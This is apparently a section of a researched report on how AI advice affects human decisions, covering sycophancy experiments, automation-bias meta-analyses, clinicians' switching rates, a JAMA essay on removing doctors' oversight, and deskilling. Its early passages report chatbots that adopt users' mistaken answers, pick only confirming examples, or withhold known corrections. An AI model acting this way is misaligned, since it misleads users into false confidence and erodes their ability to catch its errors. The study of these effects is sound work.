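A model can correct a person only if it disagrees when the person is wrong. In the worked example from the first section, the person alone is right in 80% of cases and the machine in 90%. To see the harm that agreement can do, suppose that the user now states an answer first, the model adopts it in 60% of the cases where the two would otherwise disagree, and the user follows the model's advice as readily as before.

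| Per 1,000 cases | Model keeps its own answer | Model gives way in 60% of disagreements | Model always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user wrong | 180 | 72 | 0 |
| Only the model wrong | 80 | 32 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 128 | 200 |
| User right after advice | 866 | 826 | 800 |

The benefit of advice falls from 6.6 percentage points to 2.6, and the number of cases in which the model could confirm the user's mistake rises more than sixfold. A model that always adopts the user's reading corrects no mistakes, even if it is accurate when it isn't given that reading. The model in Everett's trial similarly shifted towards the doctor's diagnoses.

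A model can also confirm a mistake without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this happens when a chatbot chooses examples to fit what the user already believes. In the experiment, people tried to guess a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. All three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

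Suppose the numbers go up to 20 and the chatbot shows 8, 10, 12. If it picks at random from all the sets that obey the rule, this example is strong evidence for the narrower guess. Only eight sets are made up of even numbers rising by two, while 1,000 are made up of any three even numbers, so the example is 125 times as likely under the narrower rule. Someone who thought the two rules equally likely should become 99% sure of the wrong one. But if the chatbot picks only examples that match the user's guess, it is equally likely to show 8, 10, 12 under either rule, so the person learns nothing about which rule is right. Someone who updates correctly but doesn't know how the chatbot chose its examples will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

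The researchers recruited 557 people and used GPT-5.1 with different instructions. Participants saw two more sets of numbers after the first and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be agreeable, free choice of examples | 11.8% | – |
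| To match the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People did no worse with the chatbot told to be agreeable, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than praise. This is a form of false confirmation, which Rosbach and colleagues looked for in pathologists, but here the support depends on what the user has just said. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the ordinary chatbot made people worse at finding the rule.

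Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs, once with a chatbot instructed to support their mistaken ideas and once with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the programs' performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. The students' confidence in their wrong beliefs fell only with the correcting chatbot.

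Another model, which was given the solutions, flagged the student's wrong ideas for both chatbots, an advantage ordinary chatbots lack. The difference in results therefore reflects whether the chatbot passed on a correction it already had. Few students could tell that one chatbot was withholding corrections. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

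## What pooled studies show and which remedies help

Experiments on decision aids differ in their tasks, participants and error rates, and many are too small to give a precise answer. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. One well-known meta-analysis in this field found that wrong advice harms decisions. Another found that people usually decide better with AI than without it, which can be true even of people who are misled when the advice is wrong.

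### Pooled estimates

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care, in *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*. They pooled four experiments comparing people who received wrong advice from software with people who had no software. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (confidence interval 11% to 44%).

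This is a relative increase, so if doctors working alone make mistakes on 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. Results from single experiments can be far from the average. When the aid in Skitka's simulator stayed silent, students relying on it missed nearly 14 times as many events as those without it. In three of the four pooled experiments, people had only one task, so wrong advice can do harm even when no other task competes for their attention.

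Goddard and colleagues' estimate covers only cases where the advice was wrong, so it can't show whether people are better off with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues counted right and wrong advice together. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where they work. To combine experiments with different scoring systems, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

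The first section's worked example, in which a person is right in 80% of cases and a machine in 90%, shows how these findings fit together.

| Comparison | Worked example | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when the machine is wrong, alone and with advice | 20% and 44% | 26% higher risk with advice |
| Accuracy on all cases, person alone and with advice | 80% and 86.6% | 0.64 standard deviations better with advice |
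| Accuracy on all cases, better party alone and person with advice | 90% and 86.6% | 0.23 standard deviations worse with advice |

The person in the example follows wrong advice more often than people did in Goddard and colleagues' four experiments, but the results are all in the same direction.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the result depended on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust themselves.

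The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the two accuracies in the example are swapped, advice lowers the person's score from 90% to 88.6%. If the person then accepts only 15% of the harmful corrections instead of 30%, the score rises to 91.3%. People who are more accurate than the machine can therefore gain from its advice, but only if they are selective about it.

The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used modern language models, although the same researchers later found a similar pattern with generative AI. Comparing the human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone is also slightly unfair to the pair, because in a small experiment the higher score may be partly due to luck.

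### Clinicians' switching rates

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), similarly found that doctors working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

Later experiments recorded clinicians' opinions before and after advice. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians judged what was wrong with patients' throats before anyone had looked inside with a camera. They then saw a language model's assessment, based on recordings of the patients' voices, and judged again. Their accuracy rose but stayed below the model's. Even without the model's cancer alert, their sensitivity for precancerous or malignant growths rose from 54% to 75%, while specificity fell from 90.6% to 88.1%.

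In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors gave 736 answers both with and without a language model. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with the model. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports less encouraging results from dermatology professionals and from non-experts judging art. The table compares how often participants in these studies adopted the AI's answer when it differed from their own, and includes Chen's prostate study for reference.

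| Task | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate scans | 27% | 11% |
| Throat disease | 39% | 30% |
| Doctors with a language model | 64% | 35% |
| Dermatology | 10% | 15% |
| Art | 31% | 33% |

The dermatology professionals were the least likely to follow advice and the non-experts judging art were much more likely to, but both groups followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice. The doctors using a language model accepted far more harmful corrections than the dermatology professionals did, but still improved by almost 12 percentage points because they also accepted most of the useful ones.

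On the art task, people who did better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some people apparently resisted all advice. A remedy that makes everyone more sceptical, as general warnings about AI errors could, may therefore reduce useful switches as well as harmful ones.

Citations had the opposite effect in the study of 46 doctors. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted right advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, and wrong advice 65% of the time, up from 8%. At these rates, adding citations would improve overall accuracy only if cases where only the doctor is wrong outnumber cases where only the model is wrong by at least 1.3 to 1. But the cases with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

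### Whether doctors should supervise a better machine

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA on 14 August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that doctors should perhaps stop checking the work of AI that outperforms them, because their checks are likely to make its decisions worse. They argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at five tasks, including taking a history, diagnosis and choosing treatment. They add that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together.

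According to Medical Economics, the authors say this happens because doctors distrust advice from algorithms, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement, and may lose skill as they rely on AI. The authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in at least some clinical workflows by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

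Some of the essay's comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that doctors matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies.

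The second step of the argument has better support, since Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same when they pooled studies. But their result is an average over experiments in which a person usually had the final say on every case. In the worked example, the person rejects 90 useful corrections and avoids 56 of the machine's errors, so supervision produces 34 fewer right answers per 1,000 cases than the machine alone. A hospital could avoid some of that loss by having doctors decide only the cases on which they do better than the machine and leaving the rest to the machine, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays.

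Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that the essay relies on the wrong measures. Most of the studies it cites score single steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and decades of work on improving hospitals have shown that better scores on such steps do not always make patients healthier. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial makes it risky to infer from test scores that patients would be better off without a doctor, although it tested clinicians who had help from AI and so doesn't show how AI would do alone.

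The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks the essay's central claim is entirely possible and is surprised that anyone disagrees, though he says many doctors were furious about it. The claim seems plausible for particular tasks where the AI consistently performs much better than doctors. It is a less convincing reason to remove the supervising doctor, because a machine that has been accurate for months may start making errors.

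### A decision aid that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (November 2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. In the trial, 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

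The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But they had written its recommendations themselves, and made them right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

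Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, as the JAMA essay would predict. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they did far better than the AI but worse than people working without it. An institution that had removed its doctors would have had no right answers by then, and one that had kept them would still have lost accuracy because of the AI's advice.

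Only six of the 48 participants later said, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

This result seems to conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI pairs do well when people are better than the AI. From the second block onwards, unaided participants were more accurate than the AI, yet its advice reduced accuracy, probably because participants didn't know they were better. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and the published procedure includes no feedback that could have corrected this impression.

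Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness might explain some of the decline. But half the participants also classified each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly. A real malfunction could be harder to notice than this one if it affected only a few patients, or easier if doctors could examine the patient.

### Judging the case first

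Having some participants classify each sound first was a test of cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think before they can follow advice. A doctor who has already chosen an answer should be more likely to notice when the machine's answer differs.

Judging before seeing the advice didn't help in this trial. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice from the start. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance, so judging first may not have done harm. But the trial makes a large benefit unlikely.

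Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had obtained a better result in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the recommendation, or click to request it. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these obstacles than with immediate explanations, though they still followed many. The more a design reduced over-reliance, the less people tended to like it. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most from the obstacles.

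Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Buçinca and colleagues' main comparison combined all three obstacles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first. Their participants could also reason about familiar foods, whereas people listening to a faint heart murmur have little to reason from. In the heart-sound trial, confidence in the first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though those answers remained as accurate as before. Giving a first answer offers little protection to people who take disagreement with the AI as a sign that they are wrong.

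Earlier experiments also give little support to having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's output. Judging first did not clearly help the radiologists in Agarwal's or Pesapane's study, or the doctors in Everett's, though the primary care doctors in Xu's study deferred less to the AI when they had formed their own view first.

Judging first still has benefits that accuracy scores don't measure. It gives a hospital the record of unaided opinions it needs to calculate switching rates. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help doctors keep their skills, though it takes extra time.

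### Learning when the machine errs

People can be selective about advice only if they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. They can learn this from immediate feedback. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people decide whether objects on an imaginary production line were defective, with advice from an AI whose errors followed a pattern. After each decision, people learned whether they had been right. They became good at overriding the AI when it failed on one easily recognised type of object. They did worse when the pattern involved several features, or when the AI failed on a type of object only some of the time.

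This suggests that it matters how predictable a machine's errors are, as well as how many it makes. A doctor can learn that a program does badly on images from one scanner, but will find it much harder to learn that the program sometimes misses small tumours in dense tissue, because the doctor can't tell which ones it will miss.

The feedback also has to arrive often enough. In the MASAI trial's usual-practice group, doctors found about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, either at screening or before the next screening. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about 34 cancers. If the software missed 14% of them, the radiologist would have about five misses a year to learn from, and might not hear about some until the women developed symptoms. Chen's radiologists received a summary of results much sooner, but still did not match the AI's accuracy.

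Feedback can also mislead people if the answers it treats as correct are wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance, or how often people accepted an AI's errors, on 50 medical images. Over-reliance was 15.6% when judged by the labels that came with the images. When the researchers instead used an independent radiologist reading and kept only the 27 images with a clear answer, it fell to 7.8%.

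Much of the difference may come from leaving out the unclear images, but the new reading also changed the answer on five of the remaining 27. On three of these, participants had agreed with the AI in 101 judgements that were mistakes under the old labels but correct under the new reading. On the other two, 51 judgements went from correct to mistaken. Feedback based on the old labels would have taught those participants to distrust the AI when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

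Hospitals and software companies are better placed than individual doctors to collect this information. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these organizations monitor systems for changes across many patients, such as a sudden shift in how often the software reports a disease. A drop in accuracy from 96% to 60% is hard to notice over ten heart sounds without feedback, but would be obvious over a thousand confirmed diagnoses. Doctors would then need to hear about the failure in time, ideally in a form specific to the case, as with the traffic lights in the second Lahore trial.

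### The effort of disagreeing

A person may accept a machine's answer despite suspecting it is wrong, because correcting it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with 2,784 participants that the International AI Safety Report describes. Participants reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task, labelling data of the kind developers use to train AI. Some only had to flag errors they found, while others also had to correct them.

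Participants who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, perhaps because finding no errors spared them the extra work. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably, and attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. The researchers assigned the correction work at random but only measured attitudes, so the results do not show that making people more sceptical would improve their performance.

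Many workplaces make disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing with it, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" call. A hospital does the same when it requires a written reason only from doctors who override the software. It could ask for a short reason either way, or let doctors flag a doubtful result with one click and send it to a colleague. Beck and colleagues' result makes such changes promising, though annotating data has much lower stakes than treating patients, and a doctor may be willing to do more work to avoid a mistake.

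### Skills that improve or decline

All of these comparisons treat a person's unaided accuracy as fixed, but months of working with a decision aid could change it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, found signs that clinicians improved. A program called AI Consult checked their notes during each visit and showed a red alert for serious problems. Over time, clinicians who saw the alerts had fewer visits in which the program's first check was red. They seemed to have learned to avoid common mistakes without being prompted.

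The study used the program's own ratings to identify mistakes, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it rated well. The ratings did correspond to those of doctors who reviewed the cases. The clinicians were also still using the program, so the study does not show how they would have performed without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of a decline in doctors' skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, whether a doctor used it depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

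| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to expect the software to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. The Kenyan program, by contrast, checked notes that clinicians had already written, so they still had to think for themselves, and they quickly learned what it would flag as wrong.

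The colonoscopy study can't establish that the software caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Detection with the software was also lower than before the software arrived. That fits a general cause such as workload, although a loss of skill could have lowered detection both with and without the software. Nobody re-examined the patients to count the growths doctors had missed.

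If the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that started measuring only after the software arrived would misjudge its benefit. It would find adenoma detection rates of 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, and might credit the software with a gain of almost three percentage points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had the software.
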